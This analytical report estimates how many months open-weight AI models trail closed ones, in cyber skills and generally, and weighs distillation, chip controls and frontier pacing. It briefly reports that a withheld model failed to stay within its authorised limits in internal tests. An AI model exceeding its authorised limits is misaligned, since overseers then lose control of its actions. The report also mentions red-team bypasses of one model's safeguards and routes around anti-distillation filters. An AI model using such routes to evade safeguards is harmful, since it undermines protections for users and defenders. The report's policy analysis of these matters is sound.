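Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview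 did so in 56.

On that measure, an open model matched one of April's two big jumps in four to five months, about as long as GLM-5.2 had taken to match the February models. This is good evidence that sudden advances in hacking reach open models without much extra delay. However, Anthropic used the results to raise concerns about the release of GLM-5.3, and the two models' success rates, 12% and 14% of attempts, are weak evidence about their other abilities.

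The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

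Irregular also found a problem that affects many cyber tests. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes only to confirm a flaw it had already found. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this. Closed models do it too, so we don't know whether this recall makes the measured lag too short or too long.

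### Why four months and six to seven months can both be right

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the top open model on its Cyber ECI, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's shortest estimate of the lag was four months, for an older and weaker open model. The two estimates use different tests and dates, and possibly different rules for ties.

The Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI says most of them measure how well a model can construct exploits. AISI's short tasks cover a wider range of skills. AISI measured a lag of four months with one kind of test and nearly seven with another, so Epoch's figure falls within AISI's range.

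The lag also grows between releases. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of 5 February on 16 June, a lag of 4.3 months. If GLM-5.3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still fell short of the April models on Epoch's index, its lag would also run from February. That lag would be 6.2 months on the day Z.ai announced the model, or 6.7 months two weeks later, when the weights were due. The better model would then have a longer lag than its predecessor, and the two estimates would be fully consistent.

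That assumes Epoch counts from GLM-5.3's release. If Epoch instead counts back from October, when it published the estimate, GLM-5.3 would have matched closed models from March or April, which is closer to Anthropic's result.

Epoch's estimates are weak evidence that open models lag further behind in hacking than in general capability. Epoch puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber and four months for models in general, but the general figure covers January to May, before GLM-5.3 existed, and Epoch counted near-ties as matches. When near-ties don't count, the general lag is six months, which removes most of the difference. CAISI used the same method and the same model for both comparisons and found a shorter lag in hacking.

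Another estimate comes from a study that measured hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. It used seven existing benchmarks and 291 new tasks, and ten professionals helped set the times for the new tasks. According to a copy of Jack Clark's newsletter on 4o4-ai, the best models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours, and the open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

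| Measurement | Open model | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Study of task length | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | over 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
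| UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench (own calculation) | Kimi K3 | 3–6 months |
| Anthropic, complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Most of the 2026 estimates are between four and seven months, which is close to the general lag. The differences between tests are larger than any consistent difference between hacking and other skills.

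The best open model for hacking isn't always the best open model overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro took the overall lead among open models in November, but Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from its training. When the leading open developer leaves out a skill, the lag in that skill depends on whether another open developer provides it.

### Programming and mathematics

Open models have already led in at least one skill, front-end coding, where Kimi K3 came first on Arena in July. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means voters would choose K3 over Fable 5 about 57% of the time. Another open model, GLM-5.2, had already come second to Fable 5 in Arena's web development ranking, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low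 Cost*.

K3, an open model, reached its rating before any closed model did, so there was no lag to measure. If a closed model later passes that rating, the lag at that level will be negative.

Front-end work is only part of programming, though. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old at the time. CAISI found a larger gap with PortBench, its private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while the four-month-old Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Depending on the kind of programming, open models in the summer of 2026 were ahead, a few weeks behind, or more than four months behind.

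In mathematics, the lag differs between easy and hard problems. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview by 2.8 percentage points on SMT 2025, a set of 58 contest problems, a difference of fewer than two problems. All the leading models score 95% or more, so the test is too easy to show a lag.

Kimi K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems written for experts, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. These scores don't directly give a lag in months, but scaling01 noted that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath when GPT-5.2 Pro was already seven months old. K3's lag on FrontierMath was therefore more than seven months, even though it led in front-end coding.

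Averaging the lag over these subjects is a sensible way to describe models in general. For K3 in July 2026, though, the average would combine no lag in one skill with more than seven months in another, and few users would experience the average lag.

### Photographs and home computers

Epoch AI tests visual reasoning with 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. At that rate of roughly five points a month, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 points. The test is small, so if each photograph counts as one question, chance alone could easily move a mid-range score by six points, more than a month of progress.

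Models that fit on one consumer graphics card lag further behind the frontier than the best open models do. In August 2025, Epoch estimated their lag at a year or less. Open models in general were then about three and a half months behind. The remaining lag, up to about eight months, was the time it took to fit the same ability into a much smaller model.

One way to do that is to train a small model on far more data. Epoch found that training data per active parameter in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models used about 20 times the ratio recommended by Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. Exceeding that ratio makes training less efficient, but the finished model is smaller and cheaper to run.

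None of the cyber lags above is for a model of this size. Even the reduced version of GLM-5.3, Flash, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a consumer graphics card. Attackers could rent larger machines, so the longer lag for home computers protects mainly against those who can't or won't.

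### Biology has no measured lag

No one appears to have published an estimate, in months, of how far open models are behind closed ones in biology. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk, comes closest to giving one. It considers GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

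CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI was testing safeguards, so it scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the scores don't measure how much biology the model knows.

GLM-5.2 scores within 1.5 points of Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions. However, the benchmark is an imperfect measure of the lag in biology because it also covers physics and chemistry, is multiple choice, and has scores close to the ceiling. The lag in answering exam questions is also weak evidence of the lag in helping somebody carry out laboratory work, which is the ability that matters most for misuse.

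### A separate lag for each capability

The fixed-lag rule therefore needs a separate version for each capability k:

Oₖ(t) = Fₖ(t − Lₖ)

The frontier can also speed up more in some capabilities than in others. Suppose new closed models reach a given level of hacking skill six months earlier than expected, but a given level of general ability only two months earlier. If each lag stays the same, open models will also reach that level of hacking skill six months earlier, and an estimate based on a general index would miss four of those months.

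If closed models first reach a dangerous skill on 1 January, open models will have it on 1 May with a four-month lag, or on 1 November with a ten-month lag. The longer lag gives defenders six more months to prepare. Both lag figures come from AISI's measurements of a single field.

There is less evidence about the lag in other fields. The general lag is a poor substitute, because K3's lead in front-end coding shows that the lag can vanish in one skill while staying long in others. AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, so they can't provide the missing figure for biology. Nobody has shown that the lag in biology is at least four months, so assuming four months may not be cautious.

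## What produces the lag, and how each cause responds to a faster frontier

Open developers trail the frontier mainly because they have less computing power than leading closed companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), two of the leading Chinese open developers, combined. Open developers still catch up because each level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, and because they can copy the leaders' methods and train on the leaders' outputs. A faster frontier could lengthen or shorten the lag, depending on what made it faster.

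### A simple model of catching up

Suppose a closed company uses C units of computing power to reach some level of capability today. An open developer has only C/k units, where k is the size of the leader's advantage. As methods improve, the computing power needed for that level falls g-fold a year, while the open developer's own computing power grows h-fold a year. After L years it has (C/k) × hᴸ units and needs C/gᴸ. It reaches the level when these are equal, which happens when (g × h)ᴸ = k. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

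L = ln k / ln(g × h)

Epoch AI treats a tenfold disadvantage as typical of Chinese and open developers, so k = 10. If the open developer's computing power stays the same, h = 1 and the lag depends only on g.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed (g) | Lag when k = 10 |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The three values of g are assumptions, and the model is only illustrative. Real estimates vary a lot. The ImageNet costs that Pilz and colleagues cite fell about 3.8-fold a year, but that figure is for image recognition and reflects cheaper chips as well as better methods. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used the relationship between capabilities and computing power to estimate that American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's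 *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* That corresponds to a g of about 13 in the formula if h = 1.

Measured lags are shorter than that. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. At the short end, DeepSeek R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, although the o1 figure is a guess. Falling costs alone would explain this only if g were around 600. Reasoning was a new method that gave large gains for little computing power, so knowing that it worked probably mattered more than having the chips.

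### Which speed-ups reach open models

Suppose closed companies double their spending on computing and open developers don't. The advantage k rises from 10 to 20, and with g at 16 the lag grows from 10 months to 13. Closed models reach each level three months sooner, but open models get there on the same date as before, so the pass-through is zero.

If someone publishes a method that halves the computing power everyone needs, closed and open developers both reach each level three months sooner, so the lag stays at 10 months and the pass-through is 1. If published methods keep improving faster, so that g rises from 16 to 60, the lag falls to 7 months. Open models then behave much as they do under the fixed-gap rule, because the leaders' advantage in computing power gives them a lead of fewer months.

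If a closed company discovers the same method and keeps it secret, it benefits as much as it would from doubling its spending. Open models again arrive no sooner, at least until the method leaks.

An index of frontier scores can't distinguish these cases, because the curve for closed models looks the same in all three. Spending data help a little. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the gap in capability has not changed much because the gap in computing power has not. But it expects the leaders' spending on data centres to widen the gap in the next few years. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

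### Copying takes time of its own

The formula assumes that open developers learn about a new method the moment a closed company does. If every method reaches them d months late, and h = 1, the lag in months is

L = 12 × ln k / ln g + d

Each month of delay adds a month to the lag. A few cases hint at how long the delay is. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, when only an outline of the method was public. Reasoning models spread within months of o1. Epoch's newsletter reports a rumour that Anthropic had the method working in about two weeks, but Anthropic has far more computing power than any open developer.

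Training the new model then takes perhaps another three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still pay to work out the details of what they copy.

When shared methods improve faster, the part of the lag that comes from computing power shrinks, but the copying delay stays the same. With k at 10, g at 16 and a three-month copying delay, the lag is 13 months. If methods improve twice as fast (g = 256), the computing part falls from 10 months to 5, and the lag falls to 8. Neither the fixed-lag rule nor the fixed-gap rule describes this exactly. As the frontier moves faster, copying and training time make up more of the lag, and the fixed-lag rule becomes more accurate.

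Closed companies also copy from open developers. They read their papers and can study their models, which is one reason Epoch doubts that the spread of methods makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. Researchers who change jobs also take ideas in both directions.

### A better closed model is a better teacher

Distillation lets followers learn from a stronger model, which companies at the frontier don't have. The leaders increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. American companies use more than half their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can collect the successful answers and train on them, which takes much less computing power than finding them by trial and error.

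Strictly, distillation trains a model on the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, but that is often enough to train on. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by R1, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. Epoch AI compares R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, with smaller models that learned from it. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8% on the MATH benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% against R1's 71.5% on GPQA, which needs more knowledge. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the benefits as uneven, and largest for skills where a developer has no training process of its own. Epoch adds that distilled models are more likely to be tuned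 for particular benchmarks. Distillation may therefore shorten the lag more on familiar tests than on real work.

When the frontier speeds up, the teacher model improves too. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who goes faster when the boat does but can't overtake it. The comparison works for skills that customers can see in a model, less well for skills that closed companies block, such as advanced hacking, and not at all for models used only in-house. A follower can't start learning from a new model until it has access, so a company that holds a model back for three months delays the distilled copies by up to three months.

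The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also describes how, once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can learn from the Chinese model without restriction. One successful campaign can therefore help every open developer, including those the American company has blocked.

### The accusations of 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they had detected Chinese companies distilling their models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report as the most detailed. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTalk notes that about 13 million of these came from MiniMax and focused on agentic coding.

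In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, mostly on software engineering and long tasks. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, The Decoder reports. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both could be partly right. Fable 5 came out in June, so Moonshot had at most six weeks to learn from it before announcing K3. That is enough time to affect the last stages of training, but Moonshot would have designed the architecture and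 done most of the pre-training earlier.

The dispute is also about whether distillation is wrong. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. Companies routinely distil their own models, and @IT gives the example of Google's Gemma, which learned from Gemini. American companies object when rivals distil their models without permission, and they base their complaints on their terms of service because the copyright position is unclear.

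If Anthropic identified the accused companies correctly, the counts show how much data those companies collected, but not how much better the resulting models were.

### How many months distillation is worth

Most attempts to measure the effect suggest that without distillation the lag would be up to twice as long.

| Estimate | Lag now | Lag without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | about 6.5 months | about 13 months |
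| Saif Khan, Centre for Technology & Statecraft | 3–6 months | almost double |
| DeepSeek staff, according to one unnamed source | 3–6 months | 9 months |

Epoch AI reaches a similar answer by a different route, guessing that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but doesn't close it. In the catch-up formula, halving the lag is the same as replacing k with its square root, so IFP's estimate means that distillation cuts a 16-fold disadvantage to a fourfold one, which is also a several-fold reduction.

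This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both estimates draw on the same experiments, in which smaller models learned from R1. R1 is an open model whose reasoning was fully visible, whereas closed companies now hide their models' reasoning. Epoch's other examples also have problems. The open model Olmo 3 matched or beat its rivals with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

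Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation. He acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, but did not say by how many months. He thinks distillation can narrow the gap but makes it hard to get ahead. ByteDance's experience suggests that even a company with plenty of researchers and money loses ground without distillation.

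Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House of Representatives committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. His evidence is that Chinese developers publish real innovations, which American researchers recognise. His view could be true even if the lag would double without distillation, because Chinese models would then still be only about a year behind.

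tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate Chinese developers' capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips and training material bought from the same suppliers. Such a split matters for the fixed-lag rule because only the American part should speed up automatically when the frontier does. If about half of Chinese progress at the margin depends on the frontier, pass-through would be well above zero and probably below 1.

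### What the closed companies have done about it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses, and expects its measures to cost it perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

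Chinese developers describe other obstacles, according to *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's summary of reporting by The Information. American models sometimes give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. They may also choose slightly unusual words, which leave a statistical fingerprint in any model trained on their output.

Even a 99% cut may leave a useful amount of data. One per cent of 200 million exchanges is 2 million, and DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples for its experiments with R1. But the remaining exchanges are less valuable without the reasoning, and followers need far more data to match a frontier model across many skills.

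There are also ways around the defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is especially hard to protect because many of the steps run on the customer's own computer, and the customer has to see them. A follower can then check the code by running it. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards.

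If the defences hold, followers lose some of the benefit of a faster frontier. The lag would first grow as they lost access to their teacher models. After that, the progress of open models would depend more on their developers' own speed, as in the independent-progress rule.

### AI that does the research

Leading companies can also use their models to build the next ones. They have the best models first, often months before release, and more chips to run them on. Their advantage in computing power therefore helps them both train models and run AI researchers. In April, Epoch AI described the gains from this as perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected that to change within a few years.

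Suppose automation doubles the speed at which closed companies improve their methods, and they keep the results secret. After six months they have made a year's worth of ordinary progress. An open developer that usually trails by 10 months, and still improves at the ordinary pace, reaches that level 22 months after the speedup began, 16 months behind the closed companies. Each further month at double speed adds another month to the lag.

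Two things could stop the lag from growing indefinitely. Secrets leak, and a method that reaches open developers a year late still helps them. Open developers also get AI research assistants, either by renting the latest closed models or by using open ones that match last year's frontier. The lag stops growing if these assistants speed up their research as much as the leaders' research sped up, but it keeps growing if the leaders' speed-up depends on having a vast number of chips.

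Researchers at Chinese companies have suggested that AI systems that build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that developers who rely on distillation won't have. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that AI-assisted training is bringing a period of great acceleration, and that blocking distillation and closing loopholes in the export rules could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. This is a forecast, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled, but the estimate doesn't cover the companies behind it. Nobody appears to have measured how much automation has lengthened the lag so far.

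### Whether and when to publish the weights

An open developer that matches the frontier doesn't add to open capability until it publishes the weights. Even developers that do publish usually wait. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) confirms that Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its launch. According to @IT, RedMonk finds that such delays are getting longer and that the reasons for them are shifting from safety reviews to business. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it was announced, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1, and never published Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model.

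A two-week delay adds two weeks to the lag however fast the frontier moves. A faster frontier could lengthen the delay if new models need longer safety checks, as GLM-5.3 did.

Developers also change their minds about openness. Most of Alibaba's models are open, but it has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu, a Chinese search company, moved toward openness after DeepSeek published R1. Money is a likely reason to close, since a developer that gives its weights away finds it harder to charge for its model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If keeping up with a faster frontier costs more, more developers may need to charge. State funding reduces that need, and China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through a fund of about $8 billion, among other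 means.

One company's decision whether to release a model's weights can change the lag by months. On 1 December 2026, the best open model on Raschka's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 91 days behind. If its weights had not been released, the lag could have been as long as Ergo's 175 days, unless another open model ranked between them.

### The restrictions of November 2026

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad. It requires licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that already provide that much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

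*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites unnamed sources on the effects on two developers. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could push the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has also started distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

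Longer intervals between a developer's open models would lengthen the average lag, even if each new model caught up as far as the last one did. Going from six months between models to twelve adds about three months. Other developers' releases in the meantime would offset part of that increase.

Press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast that chip controls and distillation limits together will lengthen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to nine. The figure comes from The Information's report of 25 November, in which one source described an internal DeepSeek estimate. According to SBS's summary, the estimate covers only the effect of stopping distillation completely, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have done. It leaves out the chip rule, which would add to the lag. Nine months is therefore a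 rough guess at the effect of one restriction, and DeepSeek has an interest in the outcome.

The two restrictions should also act at different times. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says that limits on distillation affect the later stages of training, and so the intermediate releases that come out soonest, while limits on computing power mostly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. He expects the gap to widen in the near term. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

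The new rule did not cause all of the recent widening. Tom's Hardware puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 18 points, up from 12 in October. Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the rule took effect.

The restrictions also don't apply to American developers of open models. If Chinese models fell nine months behind and Amazon or another American company kept publishing models like Ergo, the lag between closed and open models would end up closer to six months than nine.

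### The causes compared

The changes in the last two rows of the table can happen however fast the frontier moves. The design of export controls also affects several of the other rows, because it determines how large the leaders' computing advantage becomes.

| Cause | Effect on the lag when the frontier speeds up | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders spend more on computing | Longer, because open models arrive no sooner | Moderate on the direction, weak on the number of months |
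| Better methods that spread | Shorter, but no shorter than the time needed to copy and train | Moderate, mainly from reasoning models |
| Better methods that stay secret | Longer until they leak | Weak, because outsiders can't see them |
| Time needed to copy and train | About the same number of months | Moderate, from a few cases |
| Distillation | Limits the growth of the lag while followers can reach the newest models | Moderate that it helps, weak on how much |
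| AI-automated research | Longer, unless open developers' research speeds up as much | Weak, with no direct measurement of the lag |
| Delay between launch and weights | The same or longer | Strong that delays exist, weak on how they would change |
| A leading open developer stops publishing | Jumps to the lag of the next-best open model | Strong that developers switch, weak on when they will |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Longer, perhaps about nine months for Chinese models | Weak, from unnamed sources and one internal estimate |

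## What a fixed lag implies for decisions about pace

AISI measures the lag in hacking partly because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. After a capability appears in closed models and before it appears in open ones, defenders with access to the closed models can act while attackers still lack an equivalent model without safeguards. The leading companies can try to lengthen this preparation window by racing further ahead, or they can slow down so that it opens later. Which option helps defenders more depends on the pass-through.

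### How speed changes the window

Suppose the frontier reaches a dangerous level s months sooner than it otherwise would. Open models then reach it p × s months sooner, where p is the pass-through. If the window used to be L months, it is now

window = L + (1 − p) × s

Under the fixed-lag rule p is 1, so the window is L months at any speed. Racing gives defenders no extra time with the closed model, and it shortens the time before that model exists. Defenders can use that earlier time as well, for example to replace old software, train staff or stockpile vaccines.

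The frontier also gains more capability within each window. By Epoch AI's estimates, it gained about 3 index points in a five-month window before it accelerated in 2024, and now it gains about 6. If every five points brought a new kind of attack, one would arrive every four months at 15 points a year, and defenders would usually be working on one at a time. At 30 points a year, one would arrive every two months, and they would be working on two or three at once.

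### The case for staying ahead

A lead is valuable if defenders use it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Defenders could have found some of these flaws without the models, but probably not so many so quickly.

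Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the open model that ended Anthropic's head start. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the exact percentage matters less than the date the weights were released, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

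Racing can also lengthen the window if leaders advance faster than followers can copy them, which is the case where pass-through is below 1. In the earlier example, the frontier reaches a certain level in month 24 and open models reach it in month 28. The table shows what happens if the frontier gets there a year earlier or a year later.

| Pass-through | Frontier a year early: open models arrive | Window | Frontier a year late: open models arrive | Window |
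|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 16 | 4 months | month 40 | 4 months |
| 0.78 | month 19 | 6.7 months | month 37 | 1.3 months |
| 0.5 | month 22 | 10 months | month 34 | none, open models arrive 2 months before closed ones |
| 0 | month 28 | 16 months | month 28 | none, open models arrive 8 months before closed ones |

When pass-through is between 0 and 1, racing lengthens the window but also brings the open models forward. If open developers pick up half of the frontier's extra speed, pass-through is 0.78, and defenders give up 12 months without the closed model to gain 2.7 months with it. That is a good trade only if a month with the model is worth at least 4.5 months without it. In general, the threshold at pass-through p is 1/(1 − p) months. It is two months at a pass-through of 0.5, and at 1 racing is never a good trade because defenders gain no extra time with the model.

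### Software and biology

The Glasswing results suggest that, for software flaws, a month with the best closed model could easily be worth several without it. But finding a flaw protects users only after they install a fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each public fix shows attackers where a flaw was, so publishing more fixes also gives attackers more clues. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it would help more than finding another thousand flaws.

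Slow organisations benefit less from the lag. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic and argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Both may be right, since a working defence is easy to copy but still takes a hospital months to install.

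Racing is much harder to justify in biology. In Anthropic's July statement on open models, chief executive Dario Amodei worries that capable models could quickly help somebody turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He writes that defending against this would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing Covid vaccines. The usual lag of four to eight months is too short for that, even at its longest. Most of the preparation would have to happen before the dangerous closed model exists, and racing shortens that period.

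### Holding followers back

Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead mainly because he worries that an authoritarian government could build stronger models and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open. He proposes keeping powerful chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He opposes a ban on open models.

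The first two measures slow the followers without speeding up the leaders, which makes them a better way to lengthen the window for defenders. If open models take three months longer to reach a given level and the frontier reaches it on the same date as before, defenders gain three months with the closed model and lose no time before it arrives. If the nine-month estimate in Tom's Hardware is right, ending distillation would give defenders three to six more months, which is more than most plausible amounts of racing would.

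This also has a drawback for defenders, who use open models too, as Hugging Face did, and would have to wait longer for better ones. Many technology companies signed an open letter claiming that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this, thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants models tested before release to settle the question.

### The calls to pace the frontier

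On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Simon Willison lists Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI, another signatory, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. It also reports that his colleague Alex Zhao, who signed too, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

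These arguments concern competition and AI that builds AI. The lag adds a separate reason to slow down, because the sooner the leaders reach an ability, the sooner everybody can download it. The letter's core request doesn't mention open models, and neither do Gao's and Zhao's remarks. AISI gets closer when it writes that the window becomes more pressing as frontier hacking ability advances. Fasano and colleagues write that the speed of progress led Anthropic to expect Mythos Preview's abilities to spread. Both only imply that racing leads to more capable open models later, and Anthropic responded by restricting access rather than slowing down. Nobody appears to have published the full argument with an estimate of how many months earlier racing would bring these abilities to open models.

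The table above also shows the main difficulty with pacing. If only the leaders slow down and pass-through is below 1, open models arrive later but the window shrinks. With a four-month lag and a pass-through of 0.5, a slowdown that delays the frontier by eight months leaves no window at all. This quantifies the objection that slowing the leaders helps less cautious developers, and it is one reason the letter emphasizes an international effort. If the developers of open models slowed down as well, the two dates would both be later and the window would stay open.

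### Models that companies withheld in 2026

So far, this report has measured the lag from a closed model's public release. But the strongest models of 2026 often reached the public late, only in part, or not at all.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said only a small group of testers would get the full hacking functions, and it later limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Anthropic still reserves its Mythos models for vetted organisations. OpenAI went furthest with GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

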